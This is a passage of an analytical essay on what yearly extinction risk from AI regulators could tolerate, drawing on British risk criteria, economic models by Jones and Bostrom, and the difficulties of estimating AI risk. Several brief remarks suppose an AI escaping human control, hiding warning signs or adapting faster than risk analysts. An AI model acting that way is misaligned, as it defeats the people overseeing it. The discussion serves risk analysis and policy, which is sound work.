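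Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the long term unless reminded of it. The zebra result supports this, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras and more of them noticed the loss of the species. The reminder is a less neutral test because it tells participants which consideration to think about, and a reminder about survivors' suffering might have pushed the answers the other way. The utopian version goes further by changing the facts of the scenario, whereas people in an earlier survey by the same researchers expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

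The percentage of respondents who find extinction uniquely bad also doesn't show how much worse they think it is. Let the deaths of everyone now alive count as 1, and let x be the extra badness of losing the future. A catastrophe that kills 80 percent scores 0.8, and extinction scores 1 + x. The difference is 0.2 + x, which exceeds 0.8 if x is greater than 0.6. Someone who finds extinction uniquely bad therefore need only think it 1.6 times as bad as the deaths alone, which would tighten a limit by 0.2 orders of magnitude. The experiment can't distinguish such a person from Kent, for whom x is about ten million.

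With Parfit's original 99 percent, x would have to exceed 0.98, so the change to 80 percent made it easier to find extinction uniquely bad, but most people still did not. This calculation assumes that humanity would certainly recover from losing 80 percent of its members. Participants who doubted this would have counted part of the lost future as a harm of the smaller catastrophe too.

A later set of surveys shows how unstable people's numbers are. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China, while the median estimates of the actual chance were 5 and 15 percent, respectively. In another experiment, with 1,000 Americans, the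 median threshold was 20 percent, but it fell to 9.5 percent when the researchers first asked the same question about the death of a city of one million. People who were asked about the city first did not give extinction more priority over healthcare or education.

The level of risk at which people would make a problem society's top priority is much higher than the level they will tolerate. Hardly anyone thinks car crashes are society's most important problem, but few would accept a car whose brakes failed once a week. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction in isolation, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. Another American sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind law and order and ahead of transport. These answers give a regulator little basis for setting a numerical limit.

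### No recovery, no compensation and no consent

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom separates disasters that humanity could endure from those that would destroy it or permanently and drastically limit its potential. A world war with conventional weapons would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Russell makes a similar point with the example of an aeroplane that carries the whole world and never lands, so it must work perfectly forever without a test flight.

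Most of this argument repeats the case for future people, because recovery matters mainly for those who would live after it. Separately, nobody could correct an estimate of extinction risk after the event, whereas a regulator who underestimates how often tanks rupture will eventually learn of the mistake from deadly accidents. A cautious regulator might therefore aim 10 or 100 times below the extinction limit in case the estimate is wrong by that much.

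But people might learn from a smaller disaster first. Russell told Whitworth that the head of one large AI company expected no effective regulation without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regarded such a disaster as the best we can hope for. Russell's examples of such a disaster could involve thousands or millions of deaths. If warnings of this kind reliably came before extinction, the extra margin would be unnecessary. This isn't guaranteed, because an AI system able to escape permanent control might have reason to avoid giving a warning.

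The impossibility of compensation adds very little to the case for a stricter limit on extinction. After a factory explosion, a company can pay the injured and the families of the dead, while after extinction there would be nobody to pay. But money never compensates the dead themselves, and the British limit for chemical sites already covers people whom no company can repay. The threat of lawsuits also can't deter a company from a disaster that would leave no courts. That is a good reason to set a limit in advance, but not to make it stricter.

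Consent matters more in public debate. Russell asked Whitworth who gives AI developers the right to make humanity extinct "without asking us". In Bove (2026), *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, he compared their work to playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. Regulators tolerate more risk for people who have accepted it. British policy allows workers ten times the risk it allows the public, and Zamalloa-Chion lists the same ratio for individuals in the American rules on rocket launches.

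Consent could therefore justify a difference of one order of magnitude, but only for a limit that starts from the risk workers may face. Limits for the public already assume that people have not agreed to the risk. Neighbours of a chemical plant rarely chose that risk, but they can move away, which wouldn't protect anyone from extinction. Requiring everyone's consent would give each of 8.3 billion people a veto over any dangerous technology, and future generations can't consent. Russell's standard is less demanding. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that artificial general intelligence should wait until scientists are convinced by a way to make it safe and the public broadly accepts it. Even this standard would be hard to meet for a risk that crosses borders, because voters in one country can't consent for the rest of the world.

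### Never staking everything

A gambler who repeatedly stakes everything will end up with nothing, even at favourable odds. Suppose each bet has a 60 percent chance of doubling the gambler's money and a 40 percent chance of losing it all. Every bet raises the expected amount by 20 percent, but the chance of still having any money after ten bets is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* applies the same reasoning to control over AI. If each attempt to oversee a more powerful system has a probability p of failing permanently, and a new attempt takes place after every interval τ, the chance of still being in control after time t is

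(1 − p)^(t/τ)

With a 1 percent chance of failure every month, the chance of keeping control for ten years is about 30 percent. This is a strong argument against judging each AI model separately. A yearly limit on the total risk already covers every attempt made during the year, so it does not need to be stricter for this reason.

Some people go further and would reject even a single bet on humanity's survival at excellent odds. Kent appeals to the principle that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. This principle permits a line steeper than −1 but doesn't determine how steep. With the Dutch slope of −2 and the British anchor point, the limit for extinction becomes 166 million times stricter than at −1. The steeper line can still lead to more deaths overall.

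The most demanding version ranks extinction below every other loss, so that no ordinary harm or benefit can outweigh any increase in its probability. Coleman and colleagues mention such a rule, the lexical precautionary principle, as an alternative to multiplying probabilities by losses. The rule is hard to follow because it allows no risk at all. Taken literally, it would require a government to spend its whole health budget on telescopes if this reduced the chance of an undetected asteroid by one in a trillion. Kent answered the complaint that very strict criteria would halt progress by saying that nobody had shown this for limits such as 10^-15, and that careful research before an experiment could often lower the risk much further. That is a fair reply for a strict limit, but not for the lexical rule, because no amount of research can reduce a risk to zero.

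### How much stricter

| Premise | Orders of magnitude added | When the higher figure applies |
|---|---|---|
| Future people are lost | 0 to 7 | All future people count, and humanity would last a billion years |
| No recovery or learning | 0 to 2 | The estimate may be 100 times too low, and no smaller disaster would reveal it |
| No compensation | 0 | |
| No consent | 0 to 1 | The original limit was for people who had accepted the risk |
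| Never stake everything | 0 to 8 | The limit follows a slope of −2; an absolute ban has no upper figure |

Adding the highest figures would make the limit 18 orders of magnitude stricter, or about 10^-30 per year if it starts from the British line. But this counts some considerations twice. People often defend a steep line on the grounds that a society can't recover from losing everyone, which is also the reason for counting future people. Consent is already included too, because the British line applies to people who have not consented. Using only the larger of those two factors, and leaving out consent, gives about ten orders of magnitude and a limit near 10^-22 per year, the same as Kent's stricter figure.

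Almost all of the increase therefore depends on two ethical judgements, one about people who don't yet exist and the other about gambles that put everything at risk. Someone who rejects both can still defend a very strict limit on extinction by counting each death equally.

Whether the collider's risk is tolerable depends on the limit chosen. The bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years, or 2 in a billion per year, is within the more lenient of Russell's limits, slightly above the stricter one, and two million times Kent's limit for living people. Hubinger's estimate for AI, about 1 percent per year, exceeds all of them. It would have to fall by a factor of a million before a disagreement about future people could affect whether the risk is tolerable.

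## Whether AI's benefits justify accepting more risk

Most proposed limits on extinction risk do not account for what people would gain from AI. In some economic models that include these gains, a several percent chance of extinction is worth taking, and in a few cases so is a chance above 90 percent. Much of the disagreement is about whether a limit should hold regardless of the benefits.

### Three criteria in British policy

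HSE distinguishes three "pure" criteria, which regulators use alone or in combination. An equity-based criterion gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, usually by setting a maximum risk. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls, whatever the circumstances.

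Equity-based, utility-based and technology-based criteria each have faults when used alone. Equity-based limits can lead regulators to make worst-case assumptions, which exaggerate risks and lead to disproportionate costs. A utility-based criterion sets no upper bound on risk and leaves out ethical objections. A technology-based criterion can leave out cost altogether. HSE's example is a furniture maker who would have to keep a workshop as clean as a medicines factory.

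British policy applies an equity-based criterion in the intolerable region, relies mainly on a utility-based one below it, and expects good technology at every level of risk. Benefits therefore count only once a risk is under the upper limit. A plant that makes a life-saving drug has to meet the same limit as one that makes paint, unless the regulator finds "exceptional reasons" to let it continue.

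The upper limits still reflect benefits to some extent. HSE says its limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 per year, applies to risks imposed on people "in the wider interest of society", and that the tolerable level may differ between peace and war. A supporter of AI could argue that a technology with far larger benefits than a chemical plant should have a higher limit. The shipping industry has a formula for adjusting limits in this way.

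### How shipping converts revenue into deaths

Skjong and Eknes (2002), in *Societal risk and societal benefits*, proposed that an activity's tolerable risk should depend on its importance to society. Spouge and Skjong (2015), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, a report for the European Maritime Safety Agency, explain the calculation for passenger ships:

acceptable deaths per year = q × R

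Here R is the ship's yearly revenue, and q is the number of deaths per dollar of revenue in an industry that people consider safe. Spouge and Skjong used airlines, which had 414 deaths in 2012 and about $560 billion in passenger revenue, or 0.73 deaths per billion dollars. A ferry with 1,000 passengers and $50 million in yearly ticket sales would therefore be allowed 0.0365 deaths per year.

The next step is to convert this number into a criterion line of slope −1. If the ferry's curve follows the line F₁/N up to 1,000 deaths, its expected deaths are about 7.5 × F₁, just as a plant on the British line of 0.01/N has 0.075. Setting 7.5 × F₁ equal to 0.0365 gives F₁ ≈ 0.005. Spouge and Skjong put the limit of tolerability ten times higher than this line, at 0.05/N, and the boundary of negligible risk ten times lower, at 0.0005/N. The ferry's upper limit is five times more lenient than the extended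 British line for a chemical site. Spouge and Skjong intended their lines as guidelines, not rigid rules.

The same method gives a moderate answer for AI. Suppose an AI company earns $100 billion a year. At the airlines' rate, it would be allowed to cause 73 deaths per year. Spreading those deaths along an F-N curve that runs up to 8.3 billion deaths gives 3.1/N, with an upper limit of 31/N. That limit would allow a yearly extinction risk of up to 1 in 270 million, which is within Russell's range.

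But revenue is a poor measure of what AI is worth. Someone who gets a correct diagnosis from a free chatbot adds nothing to R, and neither does a model that anyone can download for free. A company that doubled its prices could be allowed to cause twice as many deaths without helping anyone more. Higher revenue estimates have already had a similar effect in shipping. The airlines' death rate per dollar in the 2015 calculation was one-seventh of the rate in the original calculation from around 2000, but the estimated ticket revenue per passenger place was six times higher, so the deaths allowed per place fell by only about 13 percent.

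Ferry passengers also buy the tickets and take the risk themselves, whereas a global AI catastrophe would kill people who had never used the product. Skjong and Eknes acknowledged that their method does not suit activities with high economic value and few workers, such as offshore oil, and AI development fits that description too.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Economists can avoid revenue by estimating how much better off people would be. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the following year, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for much faster economic growth. The answer depends on how much people value extra consumption when they are already rich. Jones uses a standard formula for the utility of a year of life with consumption c:

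u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Death has a utility of zero, and ū is a constant that makes life worth living. The parameter γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption rises, so utility always stays below ū. If γ equals 1, utility is ū + ln c, which grows without limit as consumption rises.

In the simplest version, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by a rate g each year and has a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. It should continue as long as

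δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. With growth of 10 percent and an extinction risk of 1 percent per year, society should stop when v reaches 10.

How long v takes to reach 10 depends on γ. At γ = 1, v rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, consumption only has to grow 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of about 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should never start running the AI at either value of γ. Jones says both yearly risk figures are made up.

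In a richer version, the danger occurs only once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent per year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
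| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10 percent growth, because people run out of valuable things to buy. Longer life justifies much more. In Jones's model, a 1 percent yearly death rate and a 1 percent discount rate together reduce the weight given to the future by 2 percent per year. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5 percent, which makes the future worth a third more. A society would accept up to a 25 percent chance of extinction for that gain, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. The 29 percent in the table therefore comes mostly from longer life and only slightly from wealth.

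The model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones points out that many people would reject this equivalence and that rejecting it could justify a stricter cutoff. The same equivalence made World A and World B look identical to a regulator concerned only with individual risk.

### An AI that halved the number of deaths

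A calculation without any utility function shows how much depends on longer life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose an AI halved that number. It would prevent 31 million deaths a year, and if only present lives count, this would offset a yearly extinction risk of

31 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.0037

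or about 0.4 percent. That is some three billion times the extended British line.

The average person's yearly chance of dying would stay at about 0.75 percent, with half of it coming from extinction. But if the extinction risk stayed at this level for a century, humanity would have a 31 percent chance of dying out.

Counting deaths rather than years of life makes this trade look better than it is, because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill everyone, including children. If preventing a death added ten years of life on average and extinction took 40 years from each person, the extinction risk that the benefits would offset would fall to about 0.09 percent per year. This is still almost 800 million times the British line, so counting years instead of deaths closes very little of the gap. The British line is so much lower because it was set for a chemical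 site, whose benefits are tiny compared with saving 31 million lives a year.

Under the combined British framework, however, the trade would be unacceptable no matter how many lives the AI saved. A yearly risk of 0.37 percent is 37 times the most that Britain tolerates for a member of the public. Defenders of the trade would reply that this limit protects people from an added risk, whereas the AI would leave the average person's total risk unchanged. But some people's total risk would rise. A healthy 20-year-old has a yearly chance of death of well under 0.1 percent, so halving it could not make up for a new risk of 0.37 percent.

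### Bostrom's case for launching early

Bostrom objects to the comparison that Russell and others have made between AI development and Russian roulette. He argues that a player who refuses to pull the trigger goes home safely, but everyone now alive will die without better medicine. He instead compares developing superintelligence to having a risky operation for a fatal heart condition.

The basic calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that cured ageing could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent per year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the alternative is never to build it, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

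(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any x below about 97 percent. If AI gave people only 20 more years, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

The choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. Bostrom therefore adds a rate at which the danger falls. In the simplest version, people should wait until the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

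where m₀ is today's yearly death rate of 2.5 percent (one in 40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. The following figures apply this formula to an AI that would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if someone launched it today.

| Yearly fall in the danger | Launch when the risk reaches | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
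| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Waiting is most worthwhile when safety work moves at a moderate speed. If the work is very slow, people die during the wait for little reduction in risk, and if it is very fast, only a short wait is needed. In the second row, waiting another year at the point of launch would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, but about as many people would die before they could benefit from AI as the lower risk would be expected to save.

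More detailed versions of the model change these times but keep the same pattern. The wait is usually longer if people care less about the distant future, because the extra centuries of life count for less, and shorter if life after the launch would be better. Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a superintelligence but before they deploy it, because researchers can then test the actual system. The best strategy is therefore often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

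### Who gains and who bears the risk

Heart patients choose their own operation, bear its risk and receive its benefit. Launching a superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk at once, including people who are healthy and people who refused. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs between people, and that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier one. No single risk limit would suit everyone either. If AI would add 20 years to every life, an 80-year-old with eight years left would gain life expectancy at any risk of death below 71 percent, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left should refuse any risk above 25 percent.

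Bostrom argues that a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour developing superintelligence quickly, because the people with the least time left have the most to gain. One objection is that someone who has already had 70 good years has less claim to more of them than a child has to reach 70. Bostrom thinks this objection appeals to people because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that old people value their lives, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own.

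The average can also hide a very unequal split of gains and losses. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe in the model could equally stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would then pass the basic test, because the average would be 56 years (4 percent of 1,400), more than the present 40. Few people would compare such a launch to operating on a patient, and an equity-based limit would forbid it.

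Developers have further reasons to accept more risk than the public would. As Bostrom mentions, they could receive a large share of the profits and glory. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. If they do, better safety techniques might lead them to launch sooner instead of making the launch safer. It would be unwise to let the company that profits from a launch decide how much the launch's benefits are worth.

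People may not want what the model implies they should. Olle Häggström is 58, older than most people, and by Bostrom's reckoning should be more impatient. Yet in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that the calculation assumed away almost every moral and practical problem, and expected people to cite it in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people are only one component of a plausible view, but worth analysing separately.

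The best reply on Bostrom's side is that a moratorium also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it. If a superintelligence would have cured them, 170,000 people a day would die because others were cautious. But most safety law treats causing a death differently from failing to prevent one. A company may not endanger a town to test a promising cancer drug, even if the drug would probably save more people than the test would kill.

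### What a delay would cost

The objection to delay is strongest if nothing else can provide the benefits. For the AI that halves deaths, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 83 million expected deaths, as many as the AI would prevent in 2.7 years. Suppose a developer could launch now with a 4 percent risk, or wait five years and launch with a 1 percent risk. Waiting would avoid 249 million expected deaths from extinction, but the AI would have prevented 155 million deaths in those five years. If the same reduction in risk took ten years, the AI would have prevented 310 million deaths in that time, and launching now would be better, as long as only present lives count.

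These figures assume that the number of deaths would fall as soon as the AI was launched. Bostrom expects medical advances from slightly weaker AI to take time, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. A superintelligence might design better treatments, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver them. If this took ten years whatever the launch date, a five-year delay would postpone the benefits by five years, but it wouldn't harm anyone who was going to die within the next ten years, because the treatments would come too late for them even if the AI were launched now.

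Safer ways to get the same medicine would weaken the case for haste much more. Bostrom allows that specialised AI that designs drugs but cannot run a company or write its own successor might deliver much of the benefit without the danger of losing control. If anti-ageing therapy arrived before superintelligence, it would be reasonable to wait much longer for superintelligence, because most people would still be alive when it launched.

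*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include growth without AI and the option of pausing for safety work. Both additions make an immediate gamble on AI less attractive. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice.

Pauses also have risks. Bostrom warns that research might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, and that a temporary ban might become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, ending it could cause a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI ability. A leading company could avoid some of these problems by using its lead over competitors for extra testing, but Bostrom puts current leads at only a few months. These problems are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they do not reduce the risk of launching.

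### Paying to reduce the risk

Even if AI's benefits justify its risk compared with having no AI, that risk may still be much too high if society could reduce it at a reasonable cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what a safer version is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, Americans lost nearly 4 percent of GDP by reducing economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

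How much to spend depends on how well the money works. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

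In the main version of the model, the 1 percent risk arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large. In most of the cases Jones considered, the best amount is at least 1 percent of GDP, or about $850 per American per year. Spending nothing is best only when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

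Someone who uses Jones's earlier paper to defend a 29 percent risk should also accept his later paper, because it values lives in much the same way. At such a high risk, almost any effective safety measure would be worth its cost. The British ALARP duty imposes a similar requirement to reduce risk, but only for risks already below the upper limit.

### Whether to count future people

All these trades become less attractive if we also count the lives of future people as lost in an extinction. With Kent's figure of 10^17 future lives, the AI that prevents 31 million deaths a year would offset an extinction risk of only about 3 in 10 billion per year, instead of 0.37 percent. That is still about 260 times the extended British line. A very large benefit can therefore justify relaxing an industrial limit somewhat, even for someone who counts every future life, but it can't justify the risks of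 several percent in Jones's tables.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even without counting future people, already justifies governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes, including extinction. They think counting all future lives would go too far for a democracy because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive.

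Jones found a case in which caring more about the future raises the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, discounting the future very little lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI has no effect on death rates, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves them. With halved death rates, every later generation would live longer and the population would be permanently larger, so caring more about the future increases the value of AI's benefits as well as the value of what is at risk.

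This result assumes that the only alternative to taking the risk now is never having the longer lives at all. If humanity could get the same medicine safely 50 years later, and would otherwise last a million years, waiting would lose at most about one part in 20,000 of the future. Waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced extinction risk by more than that. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003, concluding that even very long delays could be justified for the sake of future generations if they made extinction less likely. The 2026 paper favors shorter delays because it leaves those generations out.

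## Whether AI risk can be estimated well enough to apply a limit

A regulator can apply a criterion line only after someone has estimated the hazard's own F-N curve. For road accidents, this takes little more than counting. For a chemical plant, engineers combine failure records with models. For frontier AI, there is no accepted method. The European code of practice tells companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

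### Counting years without a disaster

The most direct evidence of safety is a long record without accidents. If disasters happen independently at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, the record must be long enough that a hazard with that rate would have had a 95 percent chance of causing at least one disaster:

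e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 / λ

| Limit | Highest frequency per year | Event-free years needed |
|---|---|---|
| British criterion, 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Individual limit, one event that kills everyone | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Russell's more lenient limit for extinction | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| Extended British line, extinction | 1 in 830 billion | 2.5 trillion |

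Chemical regulators can shorten the wait by pooling similar sites. Britain's 1,400 major hazard sites accumulate 15,000 site-years in about 11 years, enough to test whether the average site meets the criterion for 50 deaths. Pooling works less well for AI because copies of a model share the same flaws, so a million copies running for a year are not a million independent tests. Pooling is impossible for an event that kills everyone, because there is only one world to observe.

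AI systems also change too quickly to build up a long record. If one kind of system had been in wide use for four years without killing 50 people in a single accident, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of such accidents would be 0.75 per year, or 3,750 times the British limit. Even that record would provide little evidence about a more capable successor.

A clean record is even weaker evidence about extinction risk, because nobody would survive to observe any other record. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how this problem affected the safety case for the Brookhaven collider, which relied partly on the survival of the Moon and the stars. In 2005, when the collider had already run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers always find their own planet intact, even in a universe where most planets perish. After correcting the argument,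 they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, close to the extended British line, but they reached that figure through a long chain of physical reasoning rather than by counting years without a catastrophe.

### From fault trees to AI

Engineers can estimate the frequency of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into smaller failures that are common enough to count. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to its causes. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails.

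Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if its main pump and its backup both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if a flood that disables both pumps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the total rises to about 11 in 10,000. An analyst who knows the failure rate of every pump but overlooks the flood would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 11.

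Early estimates of reactor risk were too low, but not wildly so. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated about one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have run for about that long, so the estimate implies roughly one meltdown. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged the cores of five reactors. The worldwide rate was therefore three to five times the estimate, depending on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. The study examined two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American reactors have had one of these accidents in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. The estimate implied about a 1 in 5 chance of at least one in that time, so this could be bad luck.

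This comparison tests the frequency of meltdowns, but even 20,000 reactor-years are too few to test the frequency of accidents that kill thousands of people.

Fault trees are harder to draw for AI because a neural network can't be divided into parts with known failure rates, the way a power grid can be divided into transformers and cables. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare the task to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". An advanced system might also fail in ways its designers never considered. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), the central limitation of current risk analysis is that it can't list the possible catastrophes. If an F-N curve omits a scenario, its estimate of F is too low.

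Wisakanto and colleagues try to miss fewer scenarios by working through a system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting on the world and possible effects on society. For each scenario, assessors trace a path from the AI to the harm and multiply the probabilities of the steps, such as a capability existing, someone misusing it and the misuse causing harm. They then assign the scenario to one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, which range from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion.

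Broad bands avoid false precision, but the uncertainty grows when assessors multiply them. If a scenario has three steps and each probability is known only to within a factor of ten, the product can vary by a factor of 1,000. Under this method, assessors also report the highest risk level among the scenarios. This prevents an average from hiding a serious danger, but it does not give F, the combined frequency of all scenarios that kill at least N people. If a hundred separate scenarios could each kill a million people with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the highest frequency is 1 in 10,000 per year, but F for a million deaths is 1 in 100 per year.

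### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to model than loss of control because they happen every day. For SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

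The researchers first estimated these factors for attackers who made little or no use of AI. They asked next how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They gave best guesses and ranges, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and estimated again. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers also had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

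In the models, the AI available in late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but the size of the increase depended heavily on who estimated it. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying the estimates compounded these differences, so the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large using the human experts' estimates as using the simulated experts'. The human average also lay above the middle half of the distribution, which means a few very high values largely determined it.

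In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. This was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the extreme values that had raised the baseline average. A regulator who saw only the final figures might have concluded that AI made these attacks less dangerous.

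Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published the numbers so that experts could see which factor they disagreed about, and the comparison between human and simulated experts shows that the numbers serve this purpose. But the results are in dollars per year, not deaths, and even a reliable total could not be placed on an F-N graph unless we knew how the harm was divided between small and large attacks.

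Attackers also adapt, unlike pumps and valves. If a plant can fail in two ways, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year, repairing one fault halves the total. But if hackers have two equally good ways into a power grid and the operator blocks the one they are using, they switch to the other and the risk may not fall at all. Murray and colleagues mention a ransomware group, Cl0p, that used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them but now increasingly only steals them. They found that data more than a year old may no longer describe the threat, and that attackers rarely publish their failures, so even the past success rate is uncertain. An AI system trying to escape control could adapt in the same way, perhaps faster than analysts could update their model.

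### What a trial with 153 novices measured

Experiments can replace some of the guesses in a risk model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that resembles making a virus from a known genetic sequence. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks over eight weeks. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

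Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent) and generally got further through the steps of each task. When the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95 percent range from 0.69 to 2.35.

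In the earlier example of twenty groups attempting a chemical or biological attack, attacks that kill 50 or more people occurred 0.0002 times per year without AI, and a model was allowed to add another 0.0002. If AI changed each group's chance of success by the same factor as in the trial, the best estimate is that it would add 0.000064 attacks per year, about a third of the allowance. At the top of the trial's range, it would add 0.00027, which exceeds the allowance, and at the bottom, there would be fewer attacks than without AI. A trial of this size therefore can't show whether the hypothetical model meets the limit.

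A larger trial would narrow the range, but it would still measure only one of the factors that determine the risk. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and did not ask participants to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a complete project. The trial also could not measure how many people would attempt an attack, whether they would succeed in releasing a weapon, or how many people it would kill. If the number of groups could be anywhere from 2 to 200, the frequency would be uncertain by a factor of 100 even if researchers knew the effect of AI exactly.

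The result is also out of date, because much more capable models have come out since 2025. Hong and colleagues warn that it may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. It is still useful evidence about the accuracy of expert forecasts. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it. They overestimated how well novices in both groups would do and how much AI would help.

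### Expert estimates and the gap to the limits

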